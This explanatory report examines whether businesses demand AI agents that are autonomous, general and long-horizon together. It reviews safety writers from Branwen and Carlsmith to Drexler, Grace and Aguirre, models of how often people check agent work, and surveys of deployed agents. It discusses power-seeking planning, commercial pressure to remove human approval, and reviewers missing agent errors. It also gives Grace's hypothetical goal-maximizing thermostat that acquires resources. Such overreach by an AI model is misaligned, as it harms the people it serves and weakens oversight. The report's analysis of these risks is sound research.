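# Market demand for narrow autonomous agents versus general-purpose assistants

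## What are autonomy, generality and horizon in an AI product?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing a file, issuing a refund or sending an email, toward a goal someone has given it. Businesses buy agents for customer support, legal work, programming and much else, alongside chat assistants that answer questions on any subject. These products differ in three ways. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving or directing its steps. Generality is the range of work it can do, or that its owner allows it to do. Horizon is the length of task it completes, which researchers usually measure by the time a skilled person would need.

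Some writers on AI safety worry most about systems that are autonomous, general and long-running all at once. They disagree over whether companies will demand such systems or whether products that lack at least one of these properties can serve the market. Part of the dispute is whether commercial pressures on buyers and sellers increase all three properties together or can increase one without the others.

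### Grading the dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy (A), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G). Goal complexity roughly corresponds to what this report calls horizon. The "principal" in the table is the person or group the agent acts for.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
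| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A closely related set of tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal gives input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
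| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

They then rated four systems. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4 for autonomy, because it drives without human control, and GC.4 for goal complexity, because it has to trade off safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route. Its generality is only G.2, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, is more general but less autonomous. It gets G.3 because it could translate, advise and write code, but only A.2 because a person had to start each task and verify the answers. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets A.3, GC.2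 and G.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gets A.3, GC.4 and G.3 when it can use tools such as a web browser. Newer models have long overtaken both language models, but a product can still rate high on one scale and low on another.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also include a fourth dimension, efficacy, which is how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. Efficacy largely determines how much damage a mistake can do, so it matters commercially mainly because of liability.

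Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation, and its upper levels depend on the share of tasks that a system does alone. This causes no problem for a car, because its job is fixed. For office software, "all tasks" could mean every step of one job or every job in the office, and on the wider reading no narrow product could score highly. A scale by Morris and colleagues has a similar overlap. Its levels of autonomy correlate with its levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures. A measure that already links autonomy to generality is a poor way to test whether the two rise together.

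*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role, regardless of how broad the agent's work is. In order of increasing agent autonomy, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, which is how the paper characterizes "copilot" products such as Microsoft's. A consultant gives feedback and preferences but leaves the planning and most of the execution to the agent.

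Goal complexity is only a rough proxy for horizon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity by plan length, the number of steps a task takes, relative to the effort a person would typically need. But they also count competing objectives and constraints, which can vary independently of length. A taxi ride may take a human driver twenty minutes, yet Waymo has a goal complexity of GC.4. Copying addresses from one database to another could take a clerk two weeks, but the goal is simple. Human working time is a more useful measure for a commercial question because employers pay for it.

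### Task length, running time and permission

The best-known measurements of horizon come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the human times probably overstate how long an expert would take at work, because the people METR timed had much less context than a professional doing the equivalent job.

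The horizon is the amount of human labor a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not the time it can work unattended, and the model is usually much faster than a person (METR, 2026). An agent's run length, the time or number of steps it works between two human checks, is a separate quantity. The horizon can rise while run length falls, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out. In that study, the median run of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, at a time when METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

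A model's horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found that horizons for tasks involving visual use of a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose product has a long one in, say, bookkeeping.

A system's capability also differs from the autonomy its owner permits. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. Claude Code works this way by default, and a user who switches on automatic approval makes the product far more autonomous without changing the model. Feng and colleagues also describe a highly autonomous agent that runs all day without supervision but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

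The same gap between capability and permission exists for generality and horizon. An airline's support agent may use a model that could draft a contract, while the airline confines it to bookings and refunds. A company can also cap the number of steps an agent takes on one request. Anthropic concluded from its data that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. A firm's tight limits on its agents may therefore reflect how much risk it will accept, and they are poor evidence of what the technology can do. Permission also changes faster than capability, since a manager can spend an afternoon, or less, withdrawing an agent's authority to issue refunds.

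### Narrow agents, general assistants and the models beneath them

A narrow agent is a product that acts within one function or industry. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is sold for any kind of task. A product's scope does not determine its autonomy, so the names are slightly misleading, because "agent" suggests autonomy and "assistant" suggests supervision. Many narrow products have little autonomy. An AI scribe in a hospital, for example, drafts consultation notes that the doctor then corrects. A general-purpose assistant may work through a long assignment without anyone approving its steps. A sale that shows a preference for narrow products therefore does not by itself show a preference for autonomy.

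The industry calls narrow products "vertical", but the word has two meanings. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a market report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, uses it for products aimed at a particular industry, such as healthcare or finance. The report calls products for a job role, such as sales or programming, "departmental", and products for all functions "horizontal". McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* (2025) uses "vertical" for products specific to a business function. A coding tool, which is narrow under the definition used here, is therefore vertical in McKinsey's report but departmental in Menlo's, and market figures for "vertical AI" from the two sources do not measure the same thing.

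Most products of both kinds are built on a general model, a broadly trained AI model that can handle many sorts of work. Software companies pay to use one through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests, and build their own products around it. Tully and colleagues attribute part of the success of Cursor, a code editor, to programmers being able to use new general models in it, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as soon as they came out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect the profile of a single underlying model to vary hugely with the environment and tools around it.

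Sales are harder to interpret when a narrow product is built on a general model, because each purchase is also, indirectly, a purchase of that model. Customers who bought only narrow agents could still pay for the development of increasingly general models, even if none of them used that generality in a single product.

### When are two features complements?

To say that the market pushes two dimensions together is to say that they are complements: features that are worth more together than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose a company values a basic AI product at 10. Autonomy alone would raise the value to 14, and generality alone would raise it to 13. Separately, then, the features add 4 and 3. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, expresses the test as a double difference, which for this case is:

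(value with both − value with generality alone) − (value with autonomy alone − value with neither)

The first bracket is what autonomy adds to a product that is already general. The second is what it adds to a basic one.

| Value with both | Autonomy adds to a general product | Autonomy adds to a basic product | Double difference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 4 | +3 | Complements |
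| 17 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Independent |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | −2 | Substitutes |

Even in the bottom row, the company prefers the product with both features if both are free. A buyer's preference for a system that is both autonomous and general therefore doesn't prove that the features are complements.

*Structural models of complementary choices* (Berry, Khwaja and colleagues, 2014) also gives a second definition, under which two goods are complements if a higher price for one reduces demand for the other. The two definitions agree in Gentzkow's simple two-good model, but the price version is often easier to look for. If autonomy and generality are complements, anything that makes autonomy cheaper should also increase companies' demand for generality.

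Three dimensions give three pairs to test for complementarity, and the results may differ between pairs. Autonomy and horizon might be strong complements, while generality adds about the same value to any product. The test may also lack data. If each feature is either present or absent, there are eight possible products, and the market may offer only a few of them, so some of the values the test needs can't be observed.

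### Joint demand and joint supply

If autonomy, generality and horizon all rose in the products that companies buy, that would not show that buyers want them together, because all three could rise just by becoming cheaper to add. Take the substitutes case again, where a product with both autonomy and generality is worth 15, and suppose each feature costs the same to add. The company buys neither feature at a cost of 5 each, only autonomy at 2, and both at 0.5. Autonomy and generality therefore both rise in its purchases as technology lowers the cost, even though each feature makes the other less valuable to this buyer.

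Economists call these two possibilities joint demand and joint supply. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall described the demand for a flour mill and an oven as joint because both are used to make bread. In joint supply, one process yields several products. Refining crude oil, for example, produces gasoline, diesel and asphalt, whether or not any single customer wants all of them. Progress in general models looks much like joint supply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that better reasoning may significantly increase both autonomy and goal complexity. A better general model will often handle more kinds of work too, so one advance can make all three dimensions easier to supply.

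Shared tastes can mislead in the same way. Gentzkow found that the printed *Washington Post* and its free website were substitutes once he accounted for some readers' general taste for news. He estimated that the website reduced the newspaper's print readership by 27,000 a day. In the raw data the two had looked like strong complements, because people who like news tended to read both. Similarly, a company that is keen on AI may buy both autonomous and general tools even if neither makes the other more useful to it.

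Gentzkow addressed this problem by looking for factors that affect the appeal of one good but not the other. A fast home internet connection makes the website more attractive but not the printed paper, so a difference in print reading between people with and without one helps show whether the two are substitutes or complements. He also used repeated observations of the same people. A reader for whom the editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others, whereas a news enthusiast who treats them as substitutes is more likely to alternate.

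Three commercial forces may each affect one dimension of an AI product (autonomy, generality or horizon) more directly than the others. Verification cost is the human time and money needed to find out whether an output is right. When it is high, buyers have reason to restrict agents to work that people can check easily. Liability, the legal responsibility for harm that an agent causes, gives buyers reason to require human approval for consequential steps. Labor savings, the wages that a buyer no longer has to pay, give buyers reason to choose agents that finish work without help. This effect is most visible under outcome pricing, where the vendor charges for each finished result, such as a resolved support request, instead of for each user.

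## What have AI safety writers predicted about demand for agents?

Most well-known predictions about demand for AI agents were made before the products existed. They grew out of a debate over whether people could keep advanced AI as a "tool", an idea Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 using the example of Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky's tools and agents differ only in autonomy, so a prediction that agents will beat tools leaves largely open whether buyers want autonomy and generality together.

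### Advice and results

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that he has since revised. His premise is that buyers want results, and that advice is a poor substitute. People who use Google Maps would rather get to their destination without driving, and an investor would rather have the profit than a stock tip. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are working on agents because their users want them.

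Branwen adds that a person who has to approve each step becomes a bottleneck. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the time taken by the rest of a process limits how much you can gain by speeding up one part. If human oversight accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

Suppose a job takes 54 minutes of work and 6 minutes of human approval, and a company does one job at a time through an eight-hour day.

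| Time for the work itself | Jobs per day with approval | Jobs per day without approval | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 8.0 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 5.4 minutes | 42.1 | 88.9 | 46.8 |

Removing approval adds about fifty times as many jobs when the work is ten times faster as it does at the original speed. Speed and autonomy are therefore complements if the company has customers for the extra jobs. If it has only eight jobs a day, removing approval saves 48 minutes of a reviewer's time at either speed, so the two features are independent. A trading firm is close to the first case, while a legal department with a fixed number of contracts to review is closer to the second.

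Human checking may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Branwen writes that by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess suits his argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects commercial pressure to use them to continue.

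Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, run experiments and use more computation on hard cases. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength through self-play. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

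The proof is about capability, but buyers also decide what a system is allowed to do. A developer can train a model by trial and error and then sell a product that only drafts letters. Many of the "actions" on Branwen's list happen inside the computation, such as choosing which part of an image to process further, and no customer would ask to approve those. AlphaGo also stayed narrow, since it only played Go.

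Branwen makes a good case that autonomy becomes more valuable as AI improves, but says much less about generality, for which he quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and that some tasks would change before the programmers finished. He thought software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore have a great advantage.

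### Planning that buyers may not have asked for

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans toward an objective, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Neither is the same as autonomy. A system that can only answer questions may still count as an agentic planner, so these incentives could be strong even in a market where people approve every action.

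He gives three reasons to expect such systems, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. He argues that much of what people want done, such as launching a profitable product or running a scientific experiment, takes many steps in a complex setting with few chances for trial and error. An AI system that couldn't plan would be of limited use for such tasks.

The other reasons concern how developers make AI. Most useful tasks may lack enough training data, in which case the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one system with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each task. Planning may also emerge in a system that developers optimize for something else, such as predicting text.

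Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. He compares them to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. This is joint supply, and it differs from joint demand in a way that matters for anyone hoping to restrict such systems, because buyers who never wanted the extra property will accept a rule against it if the price stays reasonable, while those who value it will look for ways around the rule.

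Carlsmith doubts his own argument in several ways, writing that specialized systems may need less planning and that people have often been wrong to predict that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little understanding of the wider situation. He writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems that plan and have strategic awareness were not uniquely useful.

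Carlsmith also describes how a company might automate a chief executive's long-term planning without any single component that plans in this sense. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the components aim to maximize lawful earnings, though none does so alone. People could do some of this work, which would provide a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the software gets faster, for much the same reason Branwen gives.

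### General capability from bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most developed case for a demand for narrow systems separate from the demand for general agents. It proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Drexler assumes that buyers care about the scope, quality, reliability and cost of what they receive, and have no reason to care whether a single general agent provides it.

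From this Drexler argues that general agents offer "no compelling value". No single service needs every competence. Customers will keep asking for new services, so providers need a general ability to develop them, but developing a service is itself a service. A wide enough collection of services could therefore do anything a general agent could. Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover the space of possible tasks. When a task falls in a gap, a development service makes a new tile, so the task takes longer and costs more the first time.

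Drexler expects the tiles to be fairly specialized because knowledge is specialized. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations overlap little, so there isn't much to gain from learning or doing them together. Some AI systems also divide labor within one task. He describes a translation system from 2017 that sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialize in different features of language during training.

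Drexler expects AI to take direct control of fast "tactical" decisions, as in financial trading and missile defense. Strategic decisions are less urgent, the stakes are higher, and people may disagree about the criteria. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for an executive to choose among, quickly if necessary. In design work, asking the client is part of finding out what to design. If Drexler is right, clients are paying partly for some of the human involvement that appears as delay in Branwen's calculation.

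The main objection is that coordinating all these services would require a general agent. Drexler replies that coordination is one more service and can include a seamless interface to the others. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, broadly agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before a single superhuman AI exists. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one goal-directed agent. He also thinks Drexler's model may fit less well by the time AI becomes truly dangerous.

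Drexler concedes part of this, warning that connected services could behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals such as making money. An owner who only wants to make money has an obvious use for a system that needs no further direction.

For the market, the objection depends on whether a person or software passes work from one service to the next. Suppose a company has separate agents for invoices, contracts and recruitment. If a manager decides what each one does, the company has bought narrow autonomous agents, but if software decides, it has in effect bought a general autonomous system, even though every component is narrow and the coordinator is called a service.

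*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticizes him for neglecting foundation models, another name for general models. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Developers don't do this, so his picture of supply is seriously flawed.

The general model is weaker evidence against Drexler's claim about demand. He distinguished what a system knows from what it does, and argued that a translation service could draw on very broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. The airline that limits its support agent to bookings and refunds is buying something similar. But the general model makes it cheaper to add another function to a product, so vendors have less reason to stay narrow than Drexler assumed.

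### Why buyers might prefer limited initiative

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, considers how goal-directed a system buyers would want. Her spectrum runs from an ordinary thermostat to a utility maximizer, which always takes the action that scores best on some fixed measure. A thermostat near the maximizer end might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they make a desired result much more likely without searching for novel ways to achieve it.

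Grace assumes that buyers want to hand over planning but can't fully specify what they care about. A more goal-directed system saves them more effort but does more harm to whatever they forgot to mention. She argues that economic pressure should therefore favor an intermediate level of goal-directedness, at which the system achieves much of what the user wants without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Her evidence, which she admits is anecdotal, is that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She thinks buyers would choose more agency than is best for society because some of the harm falls on other people.

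Grace predicts limits on initiative, which still allow a lot of autonomy and don't require people to approve every step. One of her examples is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, and that machine could run all day unattended. She also doubts that there is much demand for AI with very long-term goals, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead. A year-long software project is short by that standard, so her argument puts little limit on how long an agent's tasks can be.

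Grace also argues that an agent may have only a small advantage over a person with equally capable tools. An agent saves the effort of moving between the person and the tool, which matters most in brief, fast tasks. Someone making a large financial decision loses almost nothing by taking out a calculator. If this is right, agents will do best in rapid interactions, while people with tools will still do most large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science. Drexler makes a similar distinction between tactics and strategy. Grace adds that employers will value an agent's work less if they can't tell whether it shares their aims.

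Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's points, or that the points don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for existential risk. They could be right about the danger even if Grace is right about demand, because a market of mostly weak pseudo-agents could still contain a few dangerous systems.

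Improvements in reliability are a bigger problem for Grace's economic prediction. She assumes that strongly goal-directed systems are hard to use without bad side effects, unless AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, advances greatly. As developers make agents easier to direct, buyers will have less reason to prefer weakly goal-directed ones. The intermediate level of goal-directedness she describes is therefore likely to rise over time, and she does not say where it will stop.

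### Value to society and value to the buyer

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which would include long ones. He wants governments to prevent that combination and encourage "Tool AI". He uses that term more broadly than Karnofsky does, to include autonomous systems that are narrow or not very capable.

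Aguirre claims that Tool AI can provide almost everything humanity wants. Some of the most capable systems are already narrow, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. The world also has plenty of physicists and medical researchers who could use better tools. Aguirre accepts that this approach would delay some cures, but considers the delay justified. He also sees room for intermediate designs. For example, a developer could devote half of a computing budget to general training and half to high performance in a narrower range of tasks.

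These arguments are about value to society. Aguirre largely agrees with the predictions of joint demand when it comes to what companies will pay for. In his account, AI companies believe customers won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools but will pay that much to replace labor, and only the combination of all three properties can replace a worker one for one. His proposal therefore relies on law. He wants caps on computation and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for systems that combine the three properties, with exemptions for systems that developers can show to be weak, narrow or passive.

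One of his examples complicates this account of demand. To show that the industry wants to replace workers, he quotes the startup investor Y Combinator, which asked founders to build "vertical AI agents" that would "automate the work entirely". But vertical agents are narrow, so the quotation shows an investor betting on autonomy without establishing whether replacing labor also requires generality.

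The main reply to Aguirre is that his separation would be unstable. Branwen argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, which puts constant pressure on any agreement to use only tools. Aguirre concedes that pushing very hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Some commercial pressure runs the other way. Aguirre points out that the expense of running large models already leads companies to produce smaller, more specialized versions.

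### Claims the market can test

Bostrom's argument implies that software able to learn new tasks will displace special-purpose products, while Drexler's implies that specialized services will remain useful however good AI becomes. The most informative evidence is what customers do after a better general model comes out. Bostrom's view gains support if they replace their narrow products with a general-purpose assistant, and Drexler's does if they stay with vendors who have switched to the new model.

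Nearly all of these writers expect companies to benefit from removing human approval for fast, routine work, so a support agent that resolves simple requests on its own isn't evidence for either side. They disagree about slow, consequential decisions. Branwen would expect companies to remove approval there too as the models improve, except where legal or similar obstacles prevent it. Drexler would expect senior staff to keep the final choice even when the AI's recommendations are excellent. Grace falls in between and would expect companies to give up approval once they can predict what the agent will do, for which a high average success rate might not be enough.

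The writers are least direct about whether breadth makes autonomy more valuable. Autonomy and generality are complements only if breadth is worth more in an agent that works alone than in a supervised assistant. A company may prefer one broad product because it dislikes managing several vendors, but that preference could be just as strong for supervised assistants. Breadth would be worth more in an autonomous agent if jobs often crossed from one function to another and each handover needed a person. For example, a customer's complaint might begin as a support request, turn into a billing correction and end as a change to a contract. In Drexler's model, a coordinating service could manage those handovers between narrow agents, so a company that buys the coordinator is also paying for breadth.

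## How does the cost of checking work affect what agents do alone?

Branwen treats human approval as a delay that companies will want to remove. A company can also keep approval but require it less often, for example by reviewing an agent's finished report but not the searches and calculations behind it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliable the agent is and how long a person takes to check its work.

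### Checking only the end of a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. For each step, the employer picks whichever of three arrangements takes the least worker time. A worker can do the step manually. AI can do it while a worker gives instructions and checks the result, which the paper calls augmentation. AI can also do the step and use the result in its own next step without anyone checking it. The paper uses "automation" only for this last arrangement.

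A chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the final result. In one example, a data scientist has to define a business question, fetch data, analyze the data, draft a report and present it. She could define the question and give the presentation herself, have AI do the three steps in between, and check only the report. In this model, a person always checks an AI step outside a chain, so a longer chain means more autonomy.

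AI succeeds at each step with some probability q. One failed step spoils the result, so the whole chain succeeds with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If it fails, the worker sends it back and AI starts again from the beginning. If t is the time a worker needs to prompt and check one attempt, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to a chain adds no further check. It costs the worker time only by making the chain more likely to fail.

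The paper illustrates this with three steps. The last column here is t/q, the expected time if AI does the step and a worker checks it separately.

| Step | Time to do it manually | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, steps 1 and 2 take less time by hand and step 3 takes less with AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the end, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. AI now does step 2 even though it fails 70% of the time, because doing that step by hand would break the chain and the worker would be back to spending 25 on step 1. The chain fails about three times in four, but each failure takes only 4 of the worker's time.

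The order of the steps also affects whether using AI saves time. In another example, two steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker's fastest option is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the worker can have AI do both and check the result once, which reduces the total to 24.2.

As AI improves, the amount of work employers give it may also change very little for a while and then jump. In a two-step version of the model, the employer gives AI only the easy step over a wide range of AI quality, then hands over both steps once quality passes a threshold. Companies that haven't given their agents more autonomy after several new AI models could still do so abruptly after the next one.

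Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two collections of workflows. One was O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. It doesn't record the order of the tasks, so they had a language model infer it. The other was a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had listed in order. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to identify which steps people gave to AI.

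Steps done with AI appeared next to each other more often than chance would produce, though the average run of these steps was only 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. When similar tasks occurred in different occupations, people were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for the task if they also used it for the one next to it, a sizable difference given that they used AI for only 13% of O\*NET tasks. AI use two steps away made almost no difference. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps that suited it were scattered. The researchers did not detect this in the occupations, perhaps because the order of the tasks was a guess.

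These are correlations, and neighboring tasks may resemble each other in ways that the statistical controls missed. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the results between AI steps. They support the prediction that AI work clusters, but they are weak evidence about how much of it people leave unchecked.

### How long should an agent work between checks?

Demirer and colleagues don't derive the cheapest number of steps between checks. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose that all steps are alike, AI succeeds at each with probability q, and a check takes the same time t however many steps it covers. A run of n steps then takes t/qⁿ of human time on average, which per step is

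t / (n × qⁿ)

A longer run spreads the check over more steps but fails more often. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the cheapest run length:

n = −1 / ln q

At q = 0.9, the best run length is 9.5 steps, and runs of 9 and 10 steps cost exactly the same. At q = 0.99, it is about 100 steps. Cutting errors to one-tenth therefore makes the best run about ten times as long.

Checking 100 steps probably takes longer than checking one. Demirer and colleagues mention that checking could take more effort as the chain gets longer, and note that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking takes less effort than the added step would on its own. If each step adds 10% of the fixed checking time t, a check of n steps takes t × (1 + 0.1n), and the run length that minimizes expected checking time per step satisfies n × (1 + 0.1n) = −1/ln q. The table also gives the agent's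 horizon in steps, using METR's 50% success rate.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Horizon | Cheapest run, fixed check | Cheapest run, check grows by 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 or 10 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 or 100 | 27 |
| 0.999 | 693 | about 1,000 | 95 |

If every check takes the same effort, the best run length grows in proportion to the horizon. If the effort grows even slightly with the amount of work to check, the horizon can increase tenfold while the best run becomes only about four times as long. If the effort were proportional to the number of steps, longer runs would save nothing, and checking every step would take the least effort overall. Long unattended runs therefore make sense mainly where the finished result is much easier to check than the work behind it. A traveler can see at a glance whether an agent booked the right flight, but a manager may have to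 open a market report's sources one at a time to tell whether it is accurate.

Autonomy and horizon are complements in this calculation. If checking effort doesn't depend on run length, switching from checking every step to the run length that needs the least checking saves 0.82t per step at q = 0.9 and 0.98t at q = 0.99, a difference of about 0.16t. Even the less reliable agent saves a lot by working alone, because in this model the only consequence of a failed run is another check.

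### When reviewers miss errors

Several other assumptions also matter. The formula treats errors as independent, but an agent that misreads an instruction may well misread it again, so retries may take longer than the formula implies. It also assumes that the agent repeats the whole run after a failure. A reviewer who can see where the work went wrong might have the agent redo only that part, which would make long runs more efficient. Finally, the formula assumes that the AI costs nothing to run. When each check takes a fixed amount of effort, only about 37% of runs succeed at the most efficient run length, so reviewers would reject nearly two out of three results, and the computing bill could be substantial.

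Reviewers don't catch every error, and assuming that they do is the mistake most likely to mislead a buyer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence on why they miss some. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a system's wrong suggestions, particularly if they see them before forming their own view. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because they no longer do the work themselves.

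Suppose the worker in the three-step example misses one bad result in ten and makes no mistakes in her own manual work. By the author's calculation, about 22% of the chains she accepts would contain an error, compared with about 1% if AI did only step 3. Her expected checking time would also fall, from 15.6 to 12.1, because she skips a retry each time she misses an error, so a company that tracked only review time would mistake her missed errors for an improvement.

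Approval fatigue may also favor longer runs. A reviewer who reads one finished result a day may catch more errors than one who approves fifty small actions, which would make the longer run both cheaper and safer. The cost of a missed error to the buyer depends partly on who is legally responsible for it.

### How often companies check

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account of how companies have set these limits. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems, all in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on run length, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than 5. Of the 31 with data on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were right, which they describe as the main method, and 52%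 used an AI model as a judge (respondents could give more than one answer).

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but works alone within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automated tests checked its output before release.

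The teams chose these limits deliberately, mostly to keep their agents reliable. They also mentioned the complexity of the problems, unpredictable planning and delays, so the cost of checking is only part of the explanation. It is probably a coincidence that ten steps is the cheapest run in the chaining model at q = 0.9, because a step in this survey may be as small as a database query, while a step in the model is a piece of work such as drafting a report.

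Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If the chaining model is right, the much more capable models released since then should have led companies to allow longer runs.

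The later evidence is weaker. In Dynatrace's *Pulse of Agentic AI 2026*, a January 2026 survey of 919 business leaders, respondents reported that people still verified 69% of agents' decisions. Only 13% of organizations used fully autonomous agents. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the leaders surveyed may not know how carefully their staff check agents' work.

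*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, seems to suggest the opposite. Agents on business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio often start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish the task without anyone involved. Some browser agents ask for permission only before risky steps such as payments.

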